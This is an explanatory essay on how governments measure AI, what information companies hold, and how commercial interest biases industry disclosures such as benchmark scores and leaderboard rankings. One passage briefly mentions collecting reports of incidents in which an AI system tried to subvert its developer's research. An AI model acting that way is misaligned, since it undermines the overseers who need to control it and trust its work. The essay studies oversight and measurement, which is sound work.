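# How governments measure, assess and forecast AI, and the problem of relying on industry data

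## What does it mean for a government to measure AI?

For a government, measuring artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do, who uses them and for what, what benefits and harms result, and how quickly all of this changes. Public bodies already measure prices, births, road traffic and disease. They began measuring AI late, and many of the figures that ministers and legislators rely on still come from the companies that build it.

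*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Better measurement would at least shorten the wait. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that it existed.

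### Inflation as a model

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. By this definition, a rough figure can be a good measurement as long as it makes an official less uncertain about a question someone has asked. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes. Assessment means judging the measurements against a standard or goal, and forecasting means estimating what they will be in the future.

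British inflation involves all four. The Office for National Statistics publishes a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of the things households buy. Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) reports that the index rose 3.1% in the year to August 2026, 3.5% in the year to September and 3.6% in the year to October. Each figure is a measurement. Comparing the figures over time is monitoring, which is needed to see that inflation is rising.

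The Bank of England, whose task is to bring inflation to 2%, makes the assessment. In the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, its rate-setting committee looked at the September figure and asked whether high energy prices had begun to push up wages and other prices. The committee found little sign of that so far, but thought the price pressure still to come was strong enough to act on. It forecast that inflation would reach around 5% by the middle of 2027 and then fall. Eight of the nine members voted to raise the Bank's interest rate by a quarter of a point, to 4%, and the ninth wanted half a point. All nine had the same statistics, which narrowed their disagreement but did not settle the decision.

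Some American laws require the government to act on a number directly, without further judgement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from about 23,000 shops and service businesses and rents from about 50,000 landlords or tenants, according to its *Consumer Price Index*. The Social Security Act ties pensions to one version of the price index calculated from this data. As a result, nearly 72 million people will receive 3.6% more from January 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

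Governments can rely on a price index because a public body defines it, collects the data itself and repeats the measurement on a schedule. The data also come from tens of thousands of respondents, so no single shop can shift the result by not responding. AI measurement lacks this protection because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

AI also lacks an agreed unit of measurement. Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, used cars to illustrate the problem in *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), an interview published by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Without a standard for horsepower, one carmaker could advertise 100,000 "foxpower" and another 700,000 "flypower", and buyers could not compare them. Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International added that nobody can say exactly where AI begins and ends. AI is a small part of the cost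 of a self-driving car, so it is unclear how much of the money that goes into such cars should count as investment in AI. People who want more public funding and people who want to show that funding is already ample have reasons to choose different answers.

### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

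A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) traces the word to land surveyors, who measured elevations from a physical mark called a bench mark. ImageNet, a well-known AI benchmark, is a large collection of labelled photographs. A model labels each picture, and its score depends on how many it gets right. An official uses the score to estimate something broader, such as how well the model recognises objects, and that estimate can be wrong. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) cites audits in which defective questions or irrelevant changes of wording altered benchmark results although the capability being measured had not changed.

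An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a benchmark is one kind. Another is the uplift study, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a comparison between people who do a task with an AI model and people who do it with, for example, only an internet connection. Governments routinely evaluate other products. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this practice with the testing of AI models.

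Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to do that many. Training compute is an input, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* stresses that inputs alone do not show what a model can do.

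Usage records are a provider's logs of who uses its models, how much and for what. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) treats these logs as the primary source of information on how people use a system in practice. Because the provider holds them, it knows much more than the government does, an example of information asymmetry. The gap is widest for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models before or without public release. Once a model is on sale, users report problems and researchers and competitors examine it, so officials can learn something about it even if the company stays silent. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no such reports or outside examination.

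### The proposal of 2021

When Jess Whittlestone and Clark wrote their paper, Whittlestone was a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Clark had moved to Anthropic. They saw companies selling AI products that could do real harm in mostly unregulated markets, and governments learning of the effects afterwards. Their examples were the spread of face recognition through firms such as Clearview AI, "deepfake" video, biased image and language systems, and recommendation systems that contributed to radicalisation. Officials who wanted to know more usually convened a group of experts, which Whittlestone and Clark thought too slow and too ad hoc.

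They believed governments could close the gap because AI research leaves a public trail. Researchers post papers openly and report scores on common benchmarks, and a reader can often work out how much computing a result required. Governments also have some warning, since the technologies causing trouble in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade. "Scaling laws", regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, gave a rough idea of systems nobody had yet built.

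This part of the case depends heavily on openness. No public paper contains a provider's usage records or describes a model that a company has kept private. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not seeking access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. Five years later, *The Closing Window* asks for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks.

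Whittlestone and Clark sorted what governments should measure into two groups. One is the capabilities and impacts of systems already in use. The 2018 project Gender Shades set a precedent by showing that commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were occasional audits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have such results continuously, because companies keep updating their systems and a product that passes a test may fail it a few months later. Where no test existed, a government could pay for one, such as a set of recordings in regional accents to check whether speech recognition works for everybody.

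The other group is new capabilities, which governments could track through the volume of research in each field, benchmark scores, and inputs such as computing power, data and money. Some of the measures they proposed combine existing ones. For example, researchers have built harder variants of ImageNet that replace ordinary pictures with confusing photographs, or with cartoons and sculptures. If scores on the original rise faster than scores on the variants, the capability of image recognition is improving faster than its reliability. They thought governments might have to create a measure for robotics, which had nothing comparable because experiments are expensive and laboratories differ.

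They listed six uses for the results:

1. Testing whether systems on the market comply with regulation, and go on complying after updates.
2. Publishing rankings, for example of the fairest systems or the most energy-efficient, so that companies compete to do well in them.
3. Giving impact assessments a common standard. Without government involvement, the authors warned, industry could end up marking its own work.
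4. Comparing the strength of different countries' AI research and industry.
5. Directing research money. A field with many papers and little progress may need targeted help, and one with fast progress and few papers may be a bargain.
6. Early warning, for instance by watching where large amounts of computing power are in use and therefore who is likely to produce highly capable systems next.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build much of this capacity themselves, because staff who work close to policymakers are more likely to measure what policy needs. The work would also train civil servants who understand the technology and can advise other departments, and it would give the state data and tools it could use to answer new questions without depending on outsiders. Contractors and universities could do part of the job, as long as government set the objectives and kept the core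 data. Whittlestone and Clark warned that a government might fund a measurement body that has no link to decision-makers and answers questions nobody has asked. They recommended starting with small pilot projects, each addressing a specific policy problem for a department that wanted the answer.

One of the two authors worked for a company that such a system would monitor, which is a reason to treat the limits they put on government access with some care, though most of the proposal would give the state more power to check companies like Anthropic. Clark went further in 2023, writing in a personal capacity just after the British government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* gave top priority to the ability to run frontier models directly, in order to check what OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were claiming about them.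 Clark also imagined government experts testing a model before its release, when ordinary customers don't yet have access.

The 2021 paper ends with three predictions of what would happen "over the coming years" if governments did not act:

- Private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI that imposes costs on other people, and governments would have no tools to deal with it.
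- The information asymmetry between government and companies would widen. Deployments would take policymakers by surprise, and they would respond with hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws.
- Somebody else would fill the gap. Most likely the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests in place of civic ones.

The predictions are hard to score because they have no dates or probabilities. They also apply only if governments ignore the proposal, and governments have since adopted parts of it.

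### Public bodies from 2021 to December 2026

- **August 2021.** Whittlestone and Clark publish their proposal.
- **2023.** The UK sets up the Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.
- **2023.** The US Census Bureau begins to ask about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), a fortnightly survey of firms.
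- **November 2023.** Governments at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, commission what becomes the *International AI Safety Report*, to give policymakers a shared scientific account of AI's capabilities and risks. The first edition appears in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.
- **November 2023.** The US government announces an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and develop guidance on their safety.
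- **2024.** The European Commission opens its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- **July 2026.** The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose purpose is to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, issues a preliminary report, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) dates to 1 July.
- **Autumn 2026.** The American institute, which had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, takes its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), of 12 October. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the US government for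 testing commercial AI systems, and it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security.

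## What would a government need to know, and who holds the information?

Officials need figures in order to decide something, and different decisions need different figures. A labour ministry that may pay for retraining wants to know about jobs in particular places. A security agency that may have to warn hospitals about a new hacking tool wants to know what an unreleased model can do. Six kinds of information cover most such decisions:

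| Information | Quantities and units | Decision it would inform | Who holds it | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips (number), electricity (megawatts), spending (dollars a year), researchers (people), training data (words or images), training compute (FLOP) | Which developers to watch; what research to fund | Chipmakers, cloud companies, developers; customs and tax offices hold some | Partly. Buildings, imports and company accounts are visible; training data is not |
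| Model capabilities | Tasks solved (%), or the gain in people's success rate when they have the model (percentage points) | Whether to demand safeguards or warn other agencies | Developers, and outside testers who have access | Yes after release, rarely before |
| Internal deployment and automated AI research | Time between first internal use and release (days), computing by activity (%), computing as a share of research spending (%) | Whether to require reports or a minimum of human involvement | Developers | Hardly at all |
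| Use across the economy | Users (people), requests by industry and region (number a month), firms using AI (%) | Which regulators should act, and where support should go | Companies that run models or build products on them; employers | Surveys can reach firms and households, but not the volume of requests |
| Effects on work and public safety | Jobs (number), pay (per hour), injuries and crimes (number a year) | Retraining, benefits, product rules | Statistics and tax offices, employers, hospitals, police | The outcomes, yes; AI's part in them, seldom |
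| Incidents | Failures and near misses (number, severity, rate per million uses) | Whether to correct or withdraw a product | Developers, firms using AI, victims | Public failures, yes; near misses, rarely |

Among the inputs to AI, people are hard to count, and nobody has a uniform figure for how many in each country can develop new AI. Perrault, who co-chairs the steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical survey of the field, discussed this problem in Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026), a public discussion of the index. Perrault thinks this number matters more than investment, partly because the same sum pays for different research in different places. An American research grant mostly pays for graduate students and perhaps a professor's summer salary, whereas European academics draw a salary for all twelve months.

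Information about other inputs has become harder to get. Sha Sajadieh, who leads the index, told the Brookings audience that developers no longer report dataset sizes for several of the most resource-intensive systems. Developers also no longer report these systems' parameter counts, the usual measure of a model's size. Companies released more than 80% of their notable models without the training code.

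The main difficulty with capabilities is timing, because a developer may have a model for months before it goes on sale. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic had an early version from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, six weeks later, which is when an official relying on the announcement would have learned of it.

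The use of AI to do AI research is even harder to observe, because it happens entirely inside the developer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of its extent and effects. One is the share of AI research spending that goes on computing. If it rises, machines may be taking over work that staff used to do. Another is how a company divides its computing power among activities, since automation would probably increase the share used to run models in-house. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from LinkedIn profiles, but a steady headcount is weak evidence that little has changed, because the number may stay high, or even grow, as long as a few essential tasks still need people.

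Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect both computing measures in confidence. Governments would also collect information on the role of AI in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, and on incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the company's research. Reports might give totals for the whole industry to protect commercial secrets, but there are so few frontier developers that each could subtract its own figure from a published total and learn a good deal about its rivals.

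Incident counts have a different weakness, which is that they don't account for how much a product is used. If reported failures double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, but an official who has only the count will conclude that the product is getting more dangerous. The count often comes from victims or the press, while the usage figures come from a company, so somebody has to combine the two.

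### Which organisation to ask

Two studies from the early years of this debate tried to work out what a government should collect and from whom. The first, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), came from a British research institute and addressed the UK government. It divided what a government could measure into five groups:

- inputs, such as data, computing power and energy
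- basic facts about a system, such as its developer, size and cost
- the process of development, including tests and ethics reviews
- direct results, such as users, revenue and recorded accidents
- side effects on others, such as carbon emissions, lost privacy or the decay of users' own skills.

The institute then looked at who already tracked these things. Epoch, a non-profit research group, had a database of more than 500 models going back to 1950, but Epoch relied on what developers chose to publish and had to estimate the rest. The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and users' reports, which are more likely to cover spectacular failures than small, common ones.

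The Ada Lovelace Institute thought government was well placed to fill three gaps in the information. It could require companies to disclose standard facts, such as the computing power behind a model. It could receive commercially sensitive information as a trusted intermediary, voluntarily or by law. And it could work with other governments on international comparisons, which matter to a country like Britain because much of the most advanced AI is developed abroad. The institute suggested starting with a public register of AI harms, regular statistics on computing power, and advance notice of large training runs. It did not want central government to collect everything. A medicines regulator understands diagnostic software better than a technology ministry does. But if every regulator questioned the same few model developers separately, the requests would overlap and conflict, so a central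 body could ask the questions once and share the answers.

Governments have since done some of this. The British and American testing institutes examine models before release under voluntary agreements, which gives them part of the sensitive information. The international scientific reviews commissioned since 2023 provide some of the comparison. Delaney and colleagues describe three measures on compulsory disclosure: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. All three call for developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use. However, the two state laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan and let the company decide much of what its reports contain.

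The second study, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024), covers products already in use and sorts the data by position in the supply chain. A model host, which runs the model on its servers and receives the requests, can report how many users there are, how requests divide by industry and region, and how often the service fails. An application developer, which builds the product people see, such as a language-learning app, is better placed to know what people use it for. It can also report how far the AI can act on its own, for example by browsing the web, and can supply anonymised conversations if users consent. Harm usually shows up outside both companies, so Stein and colleagues thought observation was a better source of data on it, though companies do hold counts of refused requests and closed accounts.

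One company may fill several of these positions. OpenAI develops and hosts the model behind ChatGPT and also runs the application. The French company Mistral developed Mistral Large, but Microsoft hosts it, so a government that asked only Mistral about the model's use would miss Microsoft's records. Use is harder to measure for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. When firms and individuals run them on their own machines, no company has the overall figures, so a government would have to survey the users.

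The sorting was meant to help connect different pieces of information. Usage data might show that many employers screen job applications with the same few systems. A bias in one of them would shut the same applicants out of many jobs, which no single employer's records would show. Stein and colleagues also saw that some requests could backfire. For example, a company that must report misuse has a reason to look for it less carefully.

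Progress on usage data has been slower than on risk reports. Of the duties that Delaney and colleagues list, the closest is in the European code, under which companies describe how a model has been used, including to develop other models. Such a description is less detailed than monthly volumes by industry and region. How far official surveys can fill the gap depends on their methods.

### Customer or insider

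In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to see no more than an ordinary customer could, so they would have objected to some of these requests. They made one exception for security, where industry and government might share confidential information about emerging threats.

An official can buy access to an AI product, test it and publish the results without the company's permission, a new law or a secure building for trade secrets. But a government that relies on this access depends on what companies publish for everything a customer cannot test. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how its dataset was built. The company cited competition and safety.

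Three months later, one of the two authors took a different position. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, called for developers of the largest or most general models to report voluntarily before and during training, and before and after release. If possible, they would give at least a month's notice of both training and release. The reports would include the results of all evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, as well as the amount of computing power, the chips and their location. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme.

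Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why the British government needed reports as well as the early access to models that three leading laboratories had just promised it. Companies ran some evaluations that government lacked the skill or capacity to repeat. Some facts about a model, such as the amount of computing used, cannot be learned by using it. And companies can report on a model before it is finished, when there is nothing yet to access.

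They also saw that secrets might leak to competitors or criminals, and that a laboratory required to report bad results might stop running the tests that produce them. They proposed strict security and assurances about how government could use the information, possibly with some protection from legal liability. But Stein and colleagues point out that where regulators in other industries guaranteed full confidentiality, commercial interests could conflict with public safety.

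The 2021 limit makes little sense for models deployed only internally, because they have no customers whose view of them a government could share. It is still a sensible starting point for products on sale. The harder question now is whether sharing inside information should be voluntary. Stein and colleagues expect governments using voluntary schemes to learn most from the companies they are on good terms with, which may not be the ones they most need to hear from. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a statutory duty in reserve for systems above some risk threshold, arguing that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is hazardous and what it needs to see. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that compulsion could reduce the amount and quality of what companies share. That is plausible for informal warnings and opinions, but much less so for a compute figure in FLOP,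 which a developer has to work out for its own budget anyway.

### Capabilities or diffusion

A government's staff cannot watch everything equally closely, whatever powers it has. Mulani and Whittlestone would start with the most advanced models. They think policymakers reacted hastily to ChatGPT because they had not anticipated new capabilities, and that governments should therefore find out earlier what models can do.

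In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. They say many heads of AI companies believe instead that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It classed AI with electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology and not a new species. If these arguments are right, officials who watch benchmark scores will keep expecting upheavals that arrive late or somewhere else, and diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, deserves most of the attention.

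The international figures give them some support. The United States leads the world in private AI investment, at about $286 billion in a year, but Sajadieh put its adoption rate at 28%, compared with more than 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Officials can't infer much about where people use AI from where the best models are made.

Some dangers, however, can arise before AI is widely adopted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and had no plans to sell it generally, because of the harm its hacking abilities could do. A thief with one copy could have attacked systems around the world even if many ordinary firms had yet to adopt AI. Automated AI research also takes place in companies that are already willing to adopt AI. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of computing power or difficulty fitting AI into existing work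 could still slow adoption there.

The two sides disagree partly about emphasis. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as well as on diffusion and its bottlenecks. A government can start measuring before it settles which side is right, because the two kinds of measurement draw on different resources. Measuring frontier capabilities and internal deployment requires access to a few companies, and a month's delay can matter a great deal. Measuring diffusion mainly requires repeated surveys. It seems right to use scarce powers of access on the frontier and to start the surveys now, even though they can look less urgent, because nobody can go back in 2030 and ask a representative sample of firms what they were doing in 2026.

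### Call centres in one region

Suppose a regional government learns that its call centres are shedding staff and has to choose a response. If AI is doing the work, it may want to retrain people for other occupations. If clients have moved contracts abroad, it may do better to compete for new ones. It would need roughly this:

| Data | Unit | Who holds it | Only companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre employment, here and in similar regions | Jobs, monthly | Statistics and tax offices | No |
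| Hiring, departures and pay | People a month; pay per hour | Tax offices, employers, job sites | No |
| Customer contacts | Calls and chats a month | Call centres and their clients | **Yes** |
| Contacts that AI resolves without a person | % of contacts | Call centres, clients, application developers | **Yes** |
| Staff time on each remaining contact | Minutes | Call centres | **Yes** |
| Work moved to other regions or countries | Contacts a month | Clients and outsourcing firms | **Yes** |
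| AI requests from customer-service products | Requests a month | Application developers and model hosts | **Yes** |
| What former staff do next | % in work; earnings | Tax and benefit offices | No |

The public data can show that jobs have gone, but not why. The number of workers a region needs is

workers = contacts × share that people handle × minutes per contact ÷ minutes each worker can give

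In a hypothetical region, people handle all of the million customer contacts that come in each month, at six minutes each. If a worker can spend 6,000 minutes a month with customers, the region needs 1,000 workers. A client then moves 100,000 contacts abroad, and AI resolves 20% of the remaining 900,000. Because AI resolves the easy ones, the average time for the rest rises to seven minutes. The region now needs 720,000 × 7 ÷ 6,000 = 840 workers, and employment statistics show a loss of 160 jobs. Without AI it would have needed 900 workers, so the lost contract accounts for 100 of the lost jobs and AI for 60. An official who knew only that AI resolved a fifth of contacts might have concluded that AI had eliminated 180 jobs.

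In real cases, the causes affect one another. Sharat Raghavan, who directs economic research at LinkedIn, told the Brookings audience that AI can raise demand for a service by making it easier to produce. If a bank's chatbot answers instantly, customers may ask more questions, some of which staff will have to handle. An audience member asked whether AI was affecting outsourced work in India and the Philippines before it affected American jobs, and the panel could offer only general hiring figures for India. The region also can't rely on managers to give the reason, because, as Perrault noted, some companies have blamed AI for layoffs when they may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

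A better test would compare call centres that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, before and after adoption. Even this could mislead if centres already losing business adopted AI to cut costs, so the comparison needs data from several years before adoption.

Call centres and their clients, rather than frontier developers, hold most of the missing data. A company that hosts a model may see many requests from a customer-service product without knowing which town's call centres are receiving fewer calls. Employers are also easier to reach. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the Office for National Statistics to compel businesses to answer its surveys, as Stein and colleagues note. The region could therefore answer most of its question without OpenAI or Anthropic, if someone asks the call centres for their figures before the centres close.

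## How does commercial interest bias the data that companies release?

Officials mostly depend on what developers choose to publish about tests run before a model's release. A company can mislead them with accurate figures. It can report selectively, for example by running a dozen tests and publishing only the four that went well, or it can state a result in the unit that makes it look best. Checking the accuracy of each figure won't reveal either practice.

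### What a company stands to gain

The bias can go either way, because a company talks to several audiences. An AI company gains if business customers believe its model can do an accountant's work, but it also gains if a committee worried about unemployment believes accountants' jobs are safe. A developer may want to play down a model's skill in chemistry if a high score would oblige it to add expensive safeguards. It may also gain by exaggerating a danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful and strict rules can burden smaller rivals more. Anthropic's warning about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview was good advertising, though it may also have been entirely accurate. Officials therefore can't correct for the bias by discounting every company's claims by a fixed percentage.

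What companies publish does lean in a recognisable direction, though. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Some of the answers:

| Information about the main model | Developers that disclose it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts with which outsiders can repeat those tests | 2 |
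| Results, at release, of risk tests run before release | 4 |
| A risk test that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Detailed statistics on the amount of use | 0 |

Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help to sell a model, whereas published risk results could help people who sue the company. This fits the gap between 12 and 4 but may not fully explain it. Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon could help a criminal, so companies also have a security reason to withhold it. That reason does not justify leaving out figures on the overlap between test questions and training data. If a model was trained on the test questions, it may have memorised the answers, and its score no longer shows how it handles new problems.

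The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI cautions that the criteria changed between the two editions, and the 2025 edition also added developers such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. The clearest sign of a real decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Scores also partly reflect how much effort companies put into the assessment. Companies that prepared their own reports scored higher, and companies' replies to their draft scores raised those scores by almost 10 points on average.

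### The best of ten

In a simple case, it is possible to calculate how much selective reporting distorts a score. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and each would score 70 on a benchmark with unlimited questions. A real benchmark has a limited number of questions, so luck pushes each score a little above or below 70. If the standard error, which measures the typical size of these deviations, is 2 points, about two in three scores fall between 68 and 72. The developer tests all ten versions and publishes only the highest score.

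The highest of the ten scores is almost certain to be too high. It falls below the true score of 70 only if all ten do, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability that all ten scores fall below a point x standard errors above the truth is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that a single score does. At x = 1, which is a score of 72 here, Φ(x) is 0.84 and Φ(x)¹⁰ is 0.18. The published score therefore exceeds 72 in 82% of cases, compared with 16% for a developer that tests a single version. On average, the highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard errors above the truth. Here that is 3.1 points, so the average published score is about 73 instead of 70.

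| Equally good versions tested | Expected overstatement, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Most of the bias comes from the first few extra tests. Going from one version to ten adds 3 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds only 2 more.

Real versions differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score is partly good engineering. If the true quality of the ten versions also varies, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score on average 4.4 points above the group's mean. Half of that gap reflects better quality and half is luck. Retesting the winner on fresh questions would separate the two, because the luck does not carry over.

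*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selection of this kind on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of chatbots. A visitor to the Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. It assumes that the results are a fair sample. Singh and colleagues assembled about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions in the Arena shortly before it launched Llama 4, Google had 10 during the first three months of 2025, and university laboratories had none.

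Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck alone could affect its score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be a little over 20 points too high. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

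None of this shows how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the private versions. Their simulations don't settle it either, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the authors disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard. They therefore had a commercial interest too, but that doesn't change the mathematical point that picking the best of several scores tends to inflate the result.

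Private testing also gave companies more data, because each version they enter in the Arena collects visitors' requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained models with different proportions of Arena data. When the proportion rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a test that closely resembles the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. A model can therefore climb the ranking by learning what Arena visitors like, and officials would be wrong to treat that climb as general progress.

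### Research that stays inside

A company can also choose which findings to release before outsiders know a study exists. In December 2025, WIRED reported, citing four unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research that put AI in a bad light, such as figures on jobs it might replace. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees left over this. One was Tom Cunningham, whose farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and being a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

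The complaint and the reply could both be true, since a team can take on more subjects and still publish fewer unwelcome results. A list of the studies the team began would settle the matter. Suppose it finished ten, of which five favoured AI, and released those five and one other. Readers would see favourable results in five studies out of six, when the real proportion was half. No outsider has such a list, and none of the accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI suppressed. The team did publish an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo, the chief economist who runs the team reports to the executive in charge of global affairs. This gives the team a reason to please the company's lobbyists but does not prove that it did.

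Other departing staff had said similar things. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 partly because the constraints on publishing had "become too much". Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. Former employees may be bitter, but their accounts deserve some weight because they saw the unpublished work and no longer need the company's approval to talk about it.

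### Units, comparisons and missing totals

Meta gives two figures for the greenhouse gases released in training Llama 4, and Wan and colleagues quote both. The first, 1,999 tons, reflects the electricity grids that supplied the computers. The second is zero, because Meta matches all the electricity it uses with clean and renewable energy. Meta deserves credit for publishing both. If it had published only the zero, the figure would not have been false, but a minister comparing it with another company's grid-based figure would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

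Companies can also choose how to present their financial figures. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, gives third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times revenue in the last quarter of 2024. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) converts this into about $16.9 billion and finds that it was the first quarter in which revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. The multiple is correct and impressive, but it hides this slowdown. The same newsletter notes that Anthropic records sales through cloud marketplaces gross, at the full price the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, one developer may report $100 of revenue and another $80 for an identical sale.

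The choice of comparison can bias results as much as the choice of unit. A drug company can make a new medicine look good by testing it against a weak alternative or an unsuitable dose of a strong one. An AI developer can similarly compare its newest model with a competitor's previous one, or allow its own model more computing time per question. Readers who see only the final bar chart cannot detect this.

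Companies often leave out totals. Some publish the environmental impact of an average request to a model but not the number of requests. If a company halved the electricity used per request from 0.6 to 0.3 watt-hours while daily requests tripled from 1 billion to 3 billion, its electricity use for requests would rise from 600 to 900 megawatt-hours a day, even though it had reported only a saving. The average also leaves out the electricity used in training.

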